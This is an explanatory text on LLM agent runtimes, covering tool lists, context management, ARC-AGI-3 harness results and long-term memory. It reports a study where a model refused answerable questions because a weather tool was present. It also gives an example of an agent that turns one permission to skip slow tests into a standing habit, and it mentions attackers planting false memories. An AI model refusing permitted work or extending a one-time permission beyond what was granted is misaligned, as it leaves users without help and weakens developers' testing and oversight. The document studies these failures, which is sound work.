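Chen and colleagues counted over 118,000 skills on two distribution sites and tested a selection with eight models. Skills lowered the score on 15 percent of tasks overall, ranging from 7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 25 percent for Qwen3-30B. In one case, a skill recommended a JavaScript library for making slides, but Devstral Small, a small model, mistook it for a command-line program and kept running commands that didn't work. Without the skill, the model used a Python library and scored 95 out of 100. Chen and colleagues were promoting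 a system that adapts skills to each model, so they had a reason to look for failures, but the case shows how advice that suits one model can mislead another.

Some runtimes also leave out some tool descriptions until the model searches for them. Claude Code initially describes only a core set, and the model can search for the others by keyword. Codex offers a similar search, by default for MCP tools. When the descriptions of outside tools would take up more than 10 percent of the context window, Hermes replaces them with descriptions of three general tools, which search for, describe and call the outside tools. Deferring descriptions shortens the preamble, but each search adds a step, and the model may never search for a tool if nothing in its context suggests that the tool exists.

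### Why more tools can hurt

At a minimum, each tool's description takes up space in the model's context. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. Sending them at every step would add up to about 2.75 million tokens over 50 steps, although caching would make most of those tokens cheaper. This is one vendor's example, and it doesn't show whether the model became worse at choosing tools.

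In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026) tested that directly. They gave four models 102 simulated tasks involving calendars, e-mail and files, and varied which of 100 tools they showed each model at each step. Some tools were near-duplicates, such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`.

One proposed method requires a hand-written contract for each tool that lists the facts the tool requires, *R*, and the facts it produces, *E*. If *s* is the set of facts known so far, the agent can use the tool when *R* ⊆ *s*, and the known facts then become *s* ∪ *E*. The runtime finds the shortest sequence of tools that leads to the goal and shows the model only the next tool in it. To move a dentist's appointment, the runtime first shows the model `search_events`, which finds the appointment's identifier, and then `update_event`, which needs that identifier.

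| Tools the model could see | Average number per step | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 24,569 |
| The 10 best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 5,039 |
| The 5 best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 4,407 |
| Every tool with its requirements met | 5.73 | 65% | 4,354 |
| Every tool on the shortest path | 1.90 | 99% | 2,555 |
| Only the next tool on that path | 1 | 99% | 2,405 |

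The 99 percent in the last row is almost guaranteed, since a model with one tool has nothing to choose between. The 17 percent of tasks that the models failed with all 100 tools is more informative. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed only 48 percent of tasks with the full list, while Claude Sonnet 4, for which the extra tools mainly wasted tokens, completed them all. The test was harsher than real work in one respect, because a task could fail as soon as the model chose a tool for which the simulation had no prepared result.

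A shorter list was not always better. Keyword matching can leave out the tool the model needs. A list of every usable tool always includes the right next one, so a missing tool can't explain the 65 percent. The cause may be that hiding later tools removes useful information. If `update_event` isn't visible yet, creating a new appointment may look like the only way to finish the job.

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) also found that well-chosen short lists helped a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model picked the right tool 93.1 percent of the time when the list's length varied with the query, and 87.1 percent when it always saw five tools. On queries where the right tool was on the list but not ranked first, the figures were 76.8 and 60.9 percent.

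Even a single unnecessary tool can make a model less accurate. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 simple questions, with and without a tool on a related subject that could not answer them. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2 to 63.5 percent when the tool was available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, although it called the tool in only 7.8 percent of cases. For example, it could identify an anemometer without the tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information.

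Paturi and colleagues suggest that this result occurred because the models treated the tool's scope as a limit on what they were allowed to answer. A crowded context window or confusion between similar tools can't explain it. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected. Adding one sentence to the system prompt restored most of the lost answers. The test used older models and short factual questions, so it isn't clear how often agents have this problem during longer tasks.

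### What a tool lets an agent do

The number of tools an agent has gives some idea of their cost and how much they might confuse the model, but not of what the agent could do to the world. Sorting tools by their effects, and by whether anyone can reverse those effects, is more useful for judging that.

| Effect | Example from the invoicing task | Ways to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Fetch issue 214 | Nothing to restore, but the model and its provider have now received the text |
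| Write | Edit `dates.py` or delete a file | Restore a saved version, if there is one |
| Communicate | Open a pull request or e-mail the customer | None; a correction can follow, but people may already have read the message |
| Spend | Rent a server to run the tests | A refund, if the seller agrees |
| Run arbitrary code | Run a shell command | Depends on what the code did |

Two tools with similar names can differ greatly in how easily their effects can be undone. A user can delete an e-mail draft, but can't reliably take back an e-mail after `send_email` has run. Reversibility also depends on where the tool acts. An edit to `dates.py` is easy to reverse if the repository's history has the earlier version, but hard if the developer never committed it. Mistral Vibe, OpenCode and Hermes take snapshots of files during a session so that users can restore them, but restoring a snapshot doesn't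 undo a sent message or a payment.

The number of wrong tool calls is a poor measure of danger, because one premature attempt to write, send, update, share or delete something could matter more than many needless searches. With all 100 tools visible, the models in Suresh Babu and Iyer's test made 1.25 wrong calls per task, but only 0.03 per task were premature attempts of this kind.

The length of the tool list is an especially poor guide to what an agent can do when one of the tools is a shell. mini-SWE-agent has only a shell, but with it the model can read files with `cat`, change them with `sed`, upload code with `git push` and contact websites with `curl`. If the machine has credentials for a cloud provider, the model can also rent servers. An agent with a shell can still send e-mail after its typed e-mail tool is removed, if the shell can reach a mail service. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut,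 2026) compared the source code of 13 coding agents and found that the number of tools per agent ranged from 0 to 37. Yet every agent that let the model act on its own could read, search, edit and execute code.

Combinations of tools can have the same effect as a shell. Suppose the invoicing agent had only two tools, one that edits files and one that runs the tests. The model could still execute any command by writing it into a test file and running the tests.

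What an agent can reach through a shell depends on the account that runs its commands, the files and credentials available to that account, and the network connections it can make. A shell in a sandbox with no network access or credentials can do less damage than a typed tool that transfers money.

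## What the model sees at each step: managing the context window

Each tool observation becomes part of the model's next input unless the runtime shortens or omits it. The model retains nothing between calls, so the runtime rebuilds that input at every step. It usually puts the preamble first, then the user's request, the history it has kept, and the newest observation. mini-SWE-agent follows the simplest policy, which is to keep everything.

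### How the input grows

If the preamble and the request together have *P* tokens, and each step adds *s* tokens, the input at step *k* has *P* + (*k* − 1)*s* tokens. Adding up *n* steps gives the total introduced earlier:

Σₖ₌₁ⁿ [*P* + (*k* − 1)*s*] = *nP* + *s*·*n*(*n* − 1)/2

With *P* = 10,000, *s* = 2,000 and *n* = 50, the preamble accounts for 500,000 tokens and the history for 2,450,000. The total is 2.95 million tokens, although the last input has only 108,000. Because the history term grows with the square of *n*, a 100-step task would need 10.9 million tokens, nearly four times as many.

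A long task therefore becomes expensive, and its input eventually exceeds the context window. In this example, that would happen at step 97 with a 200,000-token window. Prompt caching reduces the cost but doesn't free any space in the window.

### What prompt caching changes

A provider can reuse cached results only for text at the beginning of the input, called the prefix, because the model processes each token using only the tokens before it. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* says that the prefix has to match an earlier input exactly, and that caching can cut the input cost by up to 90 percent and the wait for the first token by up to 80 percent.

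Caching suits an agent's history well because each input repeats the previous one and adds something at the end. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal price to store a token for five minutes and 0.1 times the normal price to read it again. In the example, the provider would store each of 108,000 tokens once and read stored tokens 2,842,000 times in total. This would cost as much as about 419,000 tokens at the normal price, or 14 percent of the cost without caching, if nothing expired between steps.

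Measured savings are somewhat smaller. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that, in long agent tasks with three providers, caching reduced costs by 41 to 80 percent and the wait for the first token by 13 to 31 percent. Caching the system prompt but not the changing tool results gave more consistent benefits than caching everything, which sometimes made responses slower.

The need for an exact match also makes it expensive to edit the history. Suppose that at step 50 the runtime deletes an old 5,000-token test log that begins after the first 20,000 tokens. The text after the log moves, so the provider has to process and store it again. At Anthropic's rates, that step would cost the equivalent of about 106,000 tokens instead of 13,000. Each later step would save only 500, so the deletion would take more than 180 further steps to pay for itself. Frequent small deletions are therefore a poor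 way to save money, and it is better for a runtime to cut a lot at once when it needs the room.

### Truncation, elision, summaries and retained reasoning

Rolling truncation discards the oldest messages whenever the history exceeds a limit. It is easy to program and needs no extra model call, but it ignores what the messages contain. In the invoicing task, the early messages include issue 214, which gives the date the customer meant. After truncation, the model might still see its edits to `parse_date` but not the example that explained why they were necessary. The developer's request could disappear too, unless the runtime protects it.

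Elision keeps the sequence of events but cuts old tool results down to a short excerpt or a marker. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gives an example from a coding task in which the runtime cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512, keeping the beginning and the end. Cutting a test log this way often keeps the number of failures, which appears at the end, but loses error messages from the middle. The model can often recover lost details by running the tests again or reopening the file, though this takes another step. It can't recover the old contents of a web page that has since changed, unless the runtime saved a copy that the model can open.

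In compaction, a model usually writes a summary that replaces the older history. A summary can keep a conclusion from anywhere in the history, which neither truncation nor elision can do reliably. However, the model has to predict what later steps will need. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the importance of a detail may become clear only many steps after a summary has dropped it. If the summary of the invoicing task omitted the two failed tests for American customers, a later step might simplify the function and bring back the second bug. A summary can also contain a mistake, and the next model call no longer has the original text to check it against.

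Retained reasoning makes the input longer, because the runtime adds the private reasoning from earlier steps. This saves the model from repeating an analysis, but it fills the window sooner and carries wrong conclusions into later steps.

### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how much these choices can matter. It consists of turn-based puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, work out what each action does and remember what it has learned. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that maintains the benchmark, says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that humans can solve all of the games.

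The score measures efficiency as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent needs *a*, the agent earns min((*h*/*a*)², 1.15) for completing it. An agent that takes 80 actions where the baseline is 40 earns 25 percent. Later levels count for more, and a cap on each game's score prevents efficient play from making up for unfinished levels. Anyone can study the 25 public games, but ARC Prize uses a semi-private set for its official results.

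OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3 and 13.3 percent on the public set when it ran in the official runtime. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traces much of the problem to context management. The runtime discarded the model's private reasoning after every game action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, rolling truncation also removed the oldest moves.

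OpenAI rebuilt the runtime on its own interface so that it kept the model's reasoning instead of discarding it and compacted the context instead of truncating it. The same model then scored 38.3 percent on the public set and used about one sixth as many output tokens. It no longer had to interpret the whole game before every move, and it followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on this measure.

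OpenAI was testing its own model, and it doesn't give a separate score for each setting. In September, ARC Prize ran a similar comparison with the newer GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter uses the provider's own context features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table gives each run's score and its total cost to the nearest hundred dollars.

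| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

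The usual comparison, 62.7 percent against 99.9 percent, uses each harness's best score, but those two runs used different reasoning efforts. At the same effort, the gap is at least 35.9 points. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort. On the 167 game-and-effort combinations that both harnesses solved, it was about 3.66 times faster and used 49 percent fewer tokens.

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. Even with effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than its best score in the Standard harness. At that setting the model presumably had little private reasoning to retain, so the rest of the preserved conversation was probably important too. ARC Prize uses a single run per setting, so smaller differences in the table, such as the step from 98.6 to 99.9 percent,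 may be chance. The Standard score at "low" effort was half the score at "none", which is also hard to interpret without a rerun.

### Which score describes the model

ARC Prize now reports both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare when they use the same interface, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the context features its provider designed for it.

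OpenAI prefers its own settings because it trains its models to use retained reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. It recommends comparing models with tests that match this use. That is a good argument for tests meant to predict how the product will perform. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that the Provider Adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, so the higher score doesn't depend on private access.

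Another reason ARC Prize tested without a custom runtime when it launched the benchmark was to measure the model's intelligence rather than the ingenuity of people who build systems for particular games. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which a hand-crafted harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1 percent on a familiar game, while the score on an unfamiliar one was 0 percent. This objection to custom runtimes is much weaker against retained reasoning and compaction, since neither contains information about the games.

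A common interface is easier to justify when the goal is to find out which model is better. The Next Web discusses a widely repeated comparison, which also appeared in its own coverage, between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Astra used the Provider Adapter and Sol used the Standard harness, so the difference reflects both a new model and a new runtime. Astra's comparable score is 62.7 percent, still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8 percent.

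But the Standard harness also has a context policy. It asks the model to write its own notes, which favors models that are good at writing them. Astra's scores of 62.7 percent under that policy and 99.9 percent under OpenAI's therefore both measure the model together with its runtime.

### Searching a full log, and the Strands claim

A runtime can also save the complete history in a file and let the model search it. Fox and colleagues distinguish information the model accesses, which is in its context window, from information accessible to it through tools. Their method, PRO-LONG, adds every action and the resulting game board to a log. The model can then search the log for moments when the score changed, or write a program that replays old moves to test a theory about the rules. The log is complete, but a poor search can miss the relevant entry.

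Fox and colleagues tested this on the 25 public games with a limit of 500 actions per game. The baseline coding agent had the same tools and could write its own notes, but had no automatic log. Adding the log raised the average score by 15.7 to 21.0 points, depending on the model. Scores varied considerably from run to run for most models. Further additions, such as special tools for taking notes, made little difference.

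*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software project Strands Agents, builds on this method and makes a much larger claim. It reports a score of 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5, compared with the model's official 30.16 percent. The higher score is the vendor's own result, and the two setups differ in several ways besides context management.

Strands reports results for 25 games, the size of the public set, whereas the official score comes from the semi-private set. It is unclear how much this difference matters. ARC Prize expects the public games to be harder, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on them, and developers can adjust a runtime to games they have already seen.

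The tools differ more clearly. Strands gave the model a shell, text search and file operations, and let it write and run Python scripts. The model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. ARC Prize doesn't enable code execution by default in its official tests. It separately ran Astra with PRO-LONG, and it says those results describe the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no such help.

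GPT-5.5's scores allow a rough estimate of how much the tools contribute. OpenAI reports that the model scored 0.4 percent on the benchmark, while Fox and colleagues measured 41.2 percent with PRO-LONG. The log added at most 21.0 points for any model, so the coding agent must have scored about 20 percent or more without it. This suggests that the log alone explains no more than about half of the gain, though the tests used different conditions.

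Other very high scores on the public games also call for caution. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reran every game that scored below 80 with a second model and kept the better result. They disclose this, but it makes their figure a best-of-two score. ARC Prize hasn't verified it, and by default doesn't verify outside teams' scores. The Strands result should also count as unverified until someone reproduces it on unseen games.

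### Elision in a small context window

Games are unusual tasks, and coding agents fill their context windows with other material, such as source files and test logs. Lewis tested whether elision helps coding agents. The main experiment ran the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 480 seconds per attempt and a context window of only 20,480 tokens. Both versions of the agent used this model and the same runtime, Yuj, with different settings.

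The control version kept the full conversation and stopped the run when the conversation no longer fit in the context window. The treatment version began shortening old tool results when the input reached half the window. It left the four newest results intact and halved the permitted length of an older result each time the number of newer results doubled. It did not shorten the task description or the model's replies.

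Lewis then repeated the comparison on the same tasks with larger windows.

| Context window, in tokens | Solved by control | Solved by treatment | Solved only by treatment | Solved only by control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 34 | 5 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 20 | 9 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 9 | 10 |

In the smallest window, the treatment solved 29 more tasks, and a split of 34 to 5 is very unlikely to be chance. The gap was smaller in the middle window, where the evidence is borderline (*p* = 0.06), and it disappeared in the largest. These results suggest that the treatment recovered about half of the 59 tasks the control lost when its window shrank from 262,144 to 20,480 tokens, but Lewis ran the three comparisons one after another, so other changes in the setup may have affected that estimate.

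Besides elision, the treatment included a detector that looked for repeated failures or rereading without an edit and prompted the model to change its approach. It also included safeguards that corrected the form of test commands, blocked forbidden commands and shortened oversized setup output. Lewis tested these together, so the experiment can't show how much each part added.

According to the activity records, the runtime shortened old results in 140 of the 169 runs in the smallest window. The detector found a problem in only 31, so it is unlikely to explain most of the gain. The command safeguards are harder to rule out, because they intervened in 117 runs. However, the detector and the safeguards were also part of the treatment in the largest window, where they produced no visible benefit. This suggests that the use of space is the main cause, although cutting down setup output also saves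 space.

The control was also a weak baseline. It stopped when the window filled, whereas most of the runtimes in common use would truncate or summarize the history and continue. The treatment made about twice as many model calls as the control, 6,517 compared with 3,280, and ran for more than three times as long. Some of the treatment's advantage came from being able to keep working. Lewis didn't compare elision with summaries. Each version ran only once per task, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

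The benefit did carry over to other models. With the same settings and the smallest window, the number of solved tasks rose from 22 to 53 for Devstral, from 32 to 54 for Qwen3.8 and from 16 to 25 for Nemotron, although the last difference could be due to chance. All four models were open, and Lewis ran them locally in compressed form. Leading commercial models usually have much larger windows, so elision should help them mainly on tasks long enough to fill those windows.

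On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 316 tasks, the treatment raised the number solved from 31 to 72 in a window of 49,152 tokens, and again made almost no difference in the large window. On a third benchmark, FeatureBench, both versions solved five of 183 tasks in the large window, but the treatment's unfinished patches fixed more of the required behavior. The average share of target tests that went from failing to passing was 30.7 percent with the treatment and 23.9 percent without it.

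Lewis recommends enabling the treatment from the start, because nobody can know in advance whether a task will fill the window. The large-window results support this for SWE-bench, where the treatment did no visible harm. On a commercial provider's servers, however, each round of shortening would break the cached prefix, so a developer would have to weigh the lost cache against the space freed.

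## Long-term memory: what survives the session

Compaction and elision help only within one session. The next session starts with an empty history, so anything it needs from earlier work has to come from long-term memory, which the runtime stores outside the context window. One example is the invoicing agent's closing note that date order depends on the country setting.

Unlike text already in the context window, a stored note is unavailable to the model until the runtime copies it into the input. People can also open the note and correct a single fact, which distinguishes it from the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues argue that external memory also makes the model's task easier, because the model has to recognize a relevant fact rather than recall it.

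Some systems keep memories in learned parameters instead of text. *RPMem* (2026) does this with what it learns about a user across sessions. It scored 85.5 percent on PERMA, a test of remembered preferences, 13 points above a baseline that supplied the full history. But a user can't check such a memory by reading it.

### The four operations

The first operation is deciding what to write. The invoicing agent could save its whole transcript, which keeps everything but leaves a lot to search later, or it could save one sentence about date order.

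The second step is storing the memory, which means choosing a format and a location. A text file in the repository would be available to every colleague's agent, while a database entry could be limited to one user.

The third is retrieval, which means finding stored items relevant to the current task and copying them into the model's input. The runtime can do this automatically at the start of a session, or the model can trigger it with a tool call.

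The fourth is revising or deleting memories that are no longer true or wanted. This is easy to neglect because an agent with outdated memories keeps running normally.

### Note files, searchable stores and self-maintained memory

The simplest long-term memory is a plain text file, often called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that the runtime adds to the input. People can read it, edit it and track its changes. But it takes up context at every step, and the evidence that such files help is weak. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents and found that they generally followed the files' instructions, but that the files always increased cost and the number of steps. Files written by developers slightly raised the success rate and files written by models slightly lowered it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

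*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no improvement in correctness in three Python repositories, though it could only rule out gains larger than about 10 to 15 points. One way of supplying the files reduced unnecessary runs of the full test suite. Both studies tested general guidance for a repository, and a specific lesson from an earlier session might be more useful.

A searchable store can hold far more than fits in the context window. Many stores use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts. A model computes them so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. A search for "exercise" can therefore find a note about yoga that doesn't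 contain the word.

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, set up a store of this kind with Mem0, an open-source memory system:

1. The system splits past conversations into segments of at most 8,000 characters.
2. A small model, GPT-5-nano, extracts short standalone facts from each segment.
3. An embedding model turns each fact into a list of 1,536 numbers, and a database stores it.
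4. When a question arrives, the system finds the 20 facts with the most similar embeddings, and a second model answers using only those.

In the third design, the agent maintains its own memory. Barbaste and colleagues found that coding runtimes differ mainly in who writes the memory and who reviews it. In Codex, a background process extracts memories from recent sessions and removes secrets such as passwords. A sandboxed subagent with no network access then merges the memories into files, without asking the user for approval. In Gemini CLI, the model can edit its memory files directly, but a subagent that drafts new skills from finished sessions must leave them in an inbox for the user to review.

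Hermes limits its two memory files to 2,200 and 1,375 characters. It reads them into the preamble once per session so that new notes don't break the cached prefix. A correction the agent writes during a session therefore enters the preamble only in the next session.

### Generative Agents and MemGPT

*Generative Agents* (2023) used language models to simulate the inhabitants of a small village. Each character had a memory stream, a list of everything it had observed. To choose which memories to put in the model's input, the system scored each one:

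score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where *h* is the number of game hours since the system last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the system stores the memory. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation. The system rescales each score so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and it sets all the weights α to 1.

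Suppose the invoicing agent used this score to find out how to run the tests, and the project had recently replaced `make` with `pytest`. The table gives invented raw values, with the rescaled values in brackets.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Run the tests with `make test`" | 2 | 0.990 (1.00) | 5 (0.75) | 0.80 (1.00) | 2.75 |
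| "The project now uses `pytest`" | 100 | 0.606 (0.00) | 6 (1.00) | 0.70 (0.83) | 1.83 |
| "Keep commit messages short" | 20 | 0.905 (0.78) | 2 (0.00) | 0.20 (0.00) | 0.78 |

The outdated note ranks above the correction, even if it is much older, because the agent used it two hours ago and so it gets the maximum recency score. The score does not measure whether a memory is still true. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scoring scheme.

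The village system also wrote reflections, which are conclusions drawn from several memories. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, the model generated questions about those events, retrieved relevant memories and stored its conclusions with pointers to the evidence. When one character was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose the neighbor he met most often if he had no reflections, and a woman who shared his interest in research if he had them.

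*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrows a different idea, paging, from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. MemGPT treats the context window as the fast memory and keeps everything else in two databases, one for past messages and one for longer texts. When the window is about 70 percent full, the runtime adds a warning to the input so that the model can save important information with a tool call. When the window is full, the runtime removes a batch of messages, for example half a window's worth, and updates a running summary. The removed messages stay in the message database, where the model can search for them.

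GPT-4 answered 32.1 percent of questions about earlier chats correctly without MemGPT and 92.5 percent with it, but without MemGPT it was given only a lossy summary of those chats. The five sessions had about a dozen messages each, or roughly 3,000 tokens in total at the 50 tokens per message that Packer and colleagues assume elsewhere. The full history would therefore have fit in GPT-4's window of 8,192 tokens, and the experiment doesn't show that paging works better than putting the full history in the prompt.

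Paging can also fail without anyone noticing. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing the wrong record makes the answer slightly worse but produces no error message.

### Memory compared with the full history

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, of the company Bricks Technology, included the missing baseline by comparing their Mem0 system with models that received the entire conversation history. The system used GPT-5-mini to answer questions, so the first two columns of scores compare the same model with and without selection. GPT-5-mini also judged the answers, with the majority of three votes deciding each one. The table gives the percentage correct.

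| Benchmark | Questions | Average history, in tokens | Mem0 with GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 500 | 101,601 | 49.0 | 82.4 | 48.2 |
| LoCoMo | 1,986 | 15,966 | 57.7 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| PersonaMem v2 | 589 | 22,997 | 62.5 | 69.8 | 60.5 |

Mem0 trailed by the most on the first two benchmarks, which test recall of specific facts and dates from long conversations. It trailed by much less on PersonaMem v2, which tests stable preferences and habits. On LongMemEval, extraction reduced about 101,600 tokens of conversation to 2,909 tokens of facts. One question was how many days had passed between two museum visits. The system had stored an interest in "art-themed day trips" but no dates, and it answered zero. With the full history, the model correctly answered seven.

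The memory system, Mem0, cost more at first because it had to extract the facts. For a history of about 100,000 tokens, one question cost $0.0450 with Mem0 and $0.0265 with the full history. After ten questions, the total was $0.0568 with Mem0 and $0.0588 with the full history. After twenty, Mem0 was 26 percent cheaper.

That calculation assumes the provider still has the conversation in its cache from the second question on. If a user returned days later and the cache had expired, the full history would cost about $0.0265 each time, and Mem0 would be cheaper from the second question. Memory is therefore more attractive for an assistant that people use occasionally over months, provided they can accept the lower accuracy.

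The size of the accuracy gap depends on the memory system and the model. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) presents a newer system, StateMem. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem scored 65.6 percent on LongMemEval, compared with 66.6 percent for the full history and 59.4 percent for Mem0. Each score comes from a single run by StateMem's own developers.

Giving a model the full history also doesn't guarantee a good answer. GPT-OSS-120B received the full history on LongMemEval and still did slightly worse than Mem0. *AMemGym* (2026) found that most models fell below half of their best possible score as the history grew and the user's circumstances changed, and that well-designed memory systems helped considerably.

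These benchmarks all test memory by asking questions, but an agent has to act on what it remembers. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang et al., 2026) contains 701 tasks in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. In one shopping task, an agent buys a television in one session and has to choose a stand that fits it in a later one. Agents with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo performed poorly on these tasks, whether they used long contexts or external memory, so storage alone can't explain the failures.

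### Why coding agents search for exact text

Barbaste and colleagues found that none of their eleven runtimes used embeddings to retrieve code, which is surprising given how common embeddings are in memory systems. Most search by file name and with programs such as `ripgrep`, which searches files for an exact string or pattern. Aider also builds a ranked map of the functions and classes in a repository.

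Exact search suits code because programs refer to things by exact names. If the invoicing agent needs to find every call to `parse_date`, a text search returns each file and line that contains the name. An embedding search might also return `format_date` or `parse_time`, which have similar meanings but are irrelevant to the edit, and might miss a real call.

Code also changes constantly, so a runtime with an embedding index would have to update the index after each edit or risk retrieving code that no longer exists, whereas `ripgrep` reads the current files. Exact search is weaker when the agent doesn't know the right name, but the model can guess several names and search for each.

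Conversations are different, because people describe the same thing in different words. By default, OpenClaw searches past conversations using both embeddings and keywords, while Hermes uses only keywords unless the user installs a plugin. Barbaste and colleagues didn't compare the accuracy of these methods, so their finding shows what developers chose, not that embeddings would fail.

### When a note is wrong or out of date

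Suppose the invoicing program later gains a separate date-format option for each customer, but nobody updates the agent's note. When a customer complains about date order, the next agent reads the old note and changes the customer's country setting, which also changes the tax on their invoices.

The note was accurate when the agent wrote it, and it still counts as long-term memory because the definition requires only that information persists. But persistence gives the next agent no reason to believe the note, so it is safer to treat a memory as a report of how things were when it was written, which may need checking.

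Other notes are wrong from the start. An agent might misread one failed test and write, "The tax test fails at random; ignore it." This mistake is hard to correct because later agents would ignore the failures that could reveal it. The outdated `make test` command is less dangerous, since it would probably produce an error as soon as an agent tried it.

If an outdated fact stays in the store, a search can still return it after the correct one is added. *StaleBench* (2026) tested similarity search on real facts that had changed over time, and the search returned the outdated version 53 percent of the time. Both versions name the same person or thing, so they match the question about equally well. Extraction can also miss the change. In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's test, a user who had gone from two yoga classes a week to three got the answer "twice a week".

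The hardest changes to detect are those that nobody states. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who cycles to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't contradict the first, but a commuting plan should no longer include a bicycle. Their benchmark has 400 such scenarios, with three questions for each:

- The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds.
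- The second assumes that it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day.
- The third asks for help that depends on the change without mentioning it, such as a commuting plan for the week.

The best model answered only 55.2 percent of the questions correctly. Ordinary models received the conversation history in their input, so their mistakes can't be due to failed retrieval from a store. Chao and colleagues found that systems often had the newer information but didn't act on it.

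One remedy is to check for such conflicts when a new fact arrives, as a prototype by Chao and colleagues does. *TEPA* (2026) describes a system that revokes outdated memories so that retrieval can no longer put them in the prompt. A simpler precaution is to store the date and source with each note. An agent can then check a note about code against the current files, but it may have to ask the user whether a note about a broken leg is still accurate.

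### Effects on capability and risk

The main benefit of long-term memory is that an agent doesn't have to rediscover the country setting in every session, and a user doesn't have to repeat their preferences. It can also preserve procedures. In Hermes, a background agent writes new skills based on completed tasks and revises them later. Saved procedures can reduce work repeatedly, but an error in one recurs in every session that uses it. An attacker can also exploit this persistence by planting a false memory.

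Stored memories may also contain private data. A customer's address that the agent needed for one invoice could remain in a transcript, an extracted fact and a summary, so deleting one copy isn't enough. Reflections like those in Generative Agents include pointers to their evidence, which would let a runtime find the conclusions that depend on a deleted record. Revoking a memory is enough if it is merely outdated, but private data must be deleted.

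Finally, memory can make an agent behave differently from the version its developers tested. Suppose they test it with an empty memory, and a user later lets it skip the slow tests for one urgent fix. If the agent records this as "The user prefers to skip the slow tests", it may skip them in every later session. The weights and the runtime's code haven't changed since the developers' test, but the input has, and each user's agent accumulates different notes. Developers can catch some of these changes by also testing the agent with memories from long use.

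## The loop that plans, acts and decides when to stop

Stored notes, the user's request and the recent history all reach the model through the agent loop, which looks like this in outline:

```text
history = [task]
repeat:
    input = assemble(preamble, notes, history)
    response = call_model(input)
    append response to history
    if response contains no tool call:
        stop: "finished"
    for each tool call in response:
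        observation = execute(tool call)
        append observation to history
    save history
    if the budget is used up:
        stop: "out of budget"
    if history shows no progress:
        stop: "stuck"
```

The function `assemble` does the work of context management, and `execute` includes validation and the permission check.

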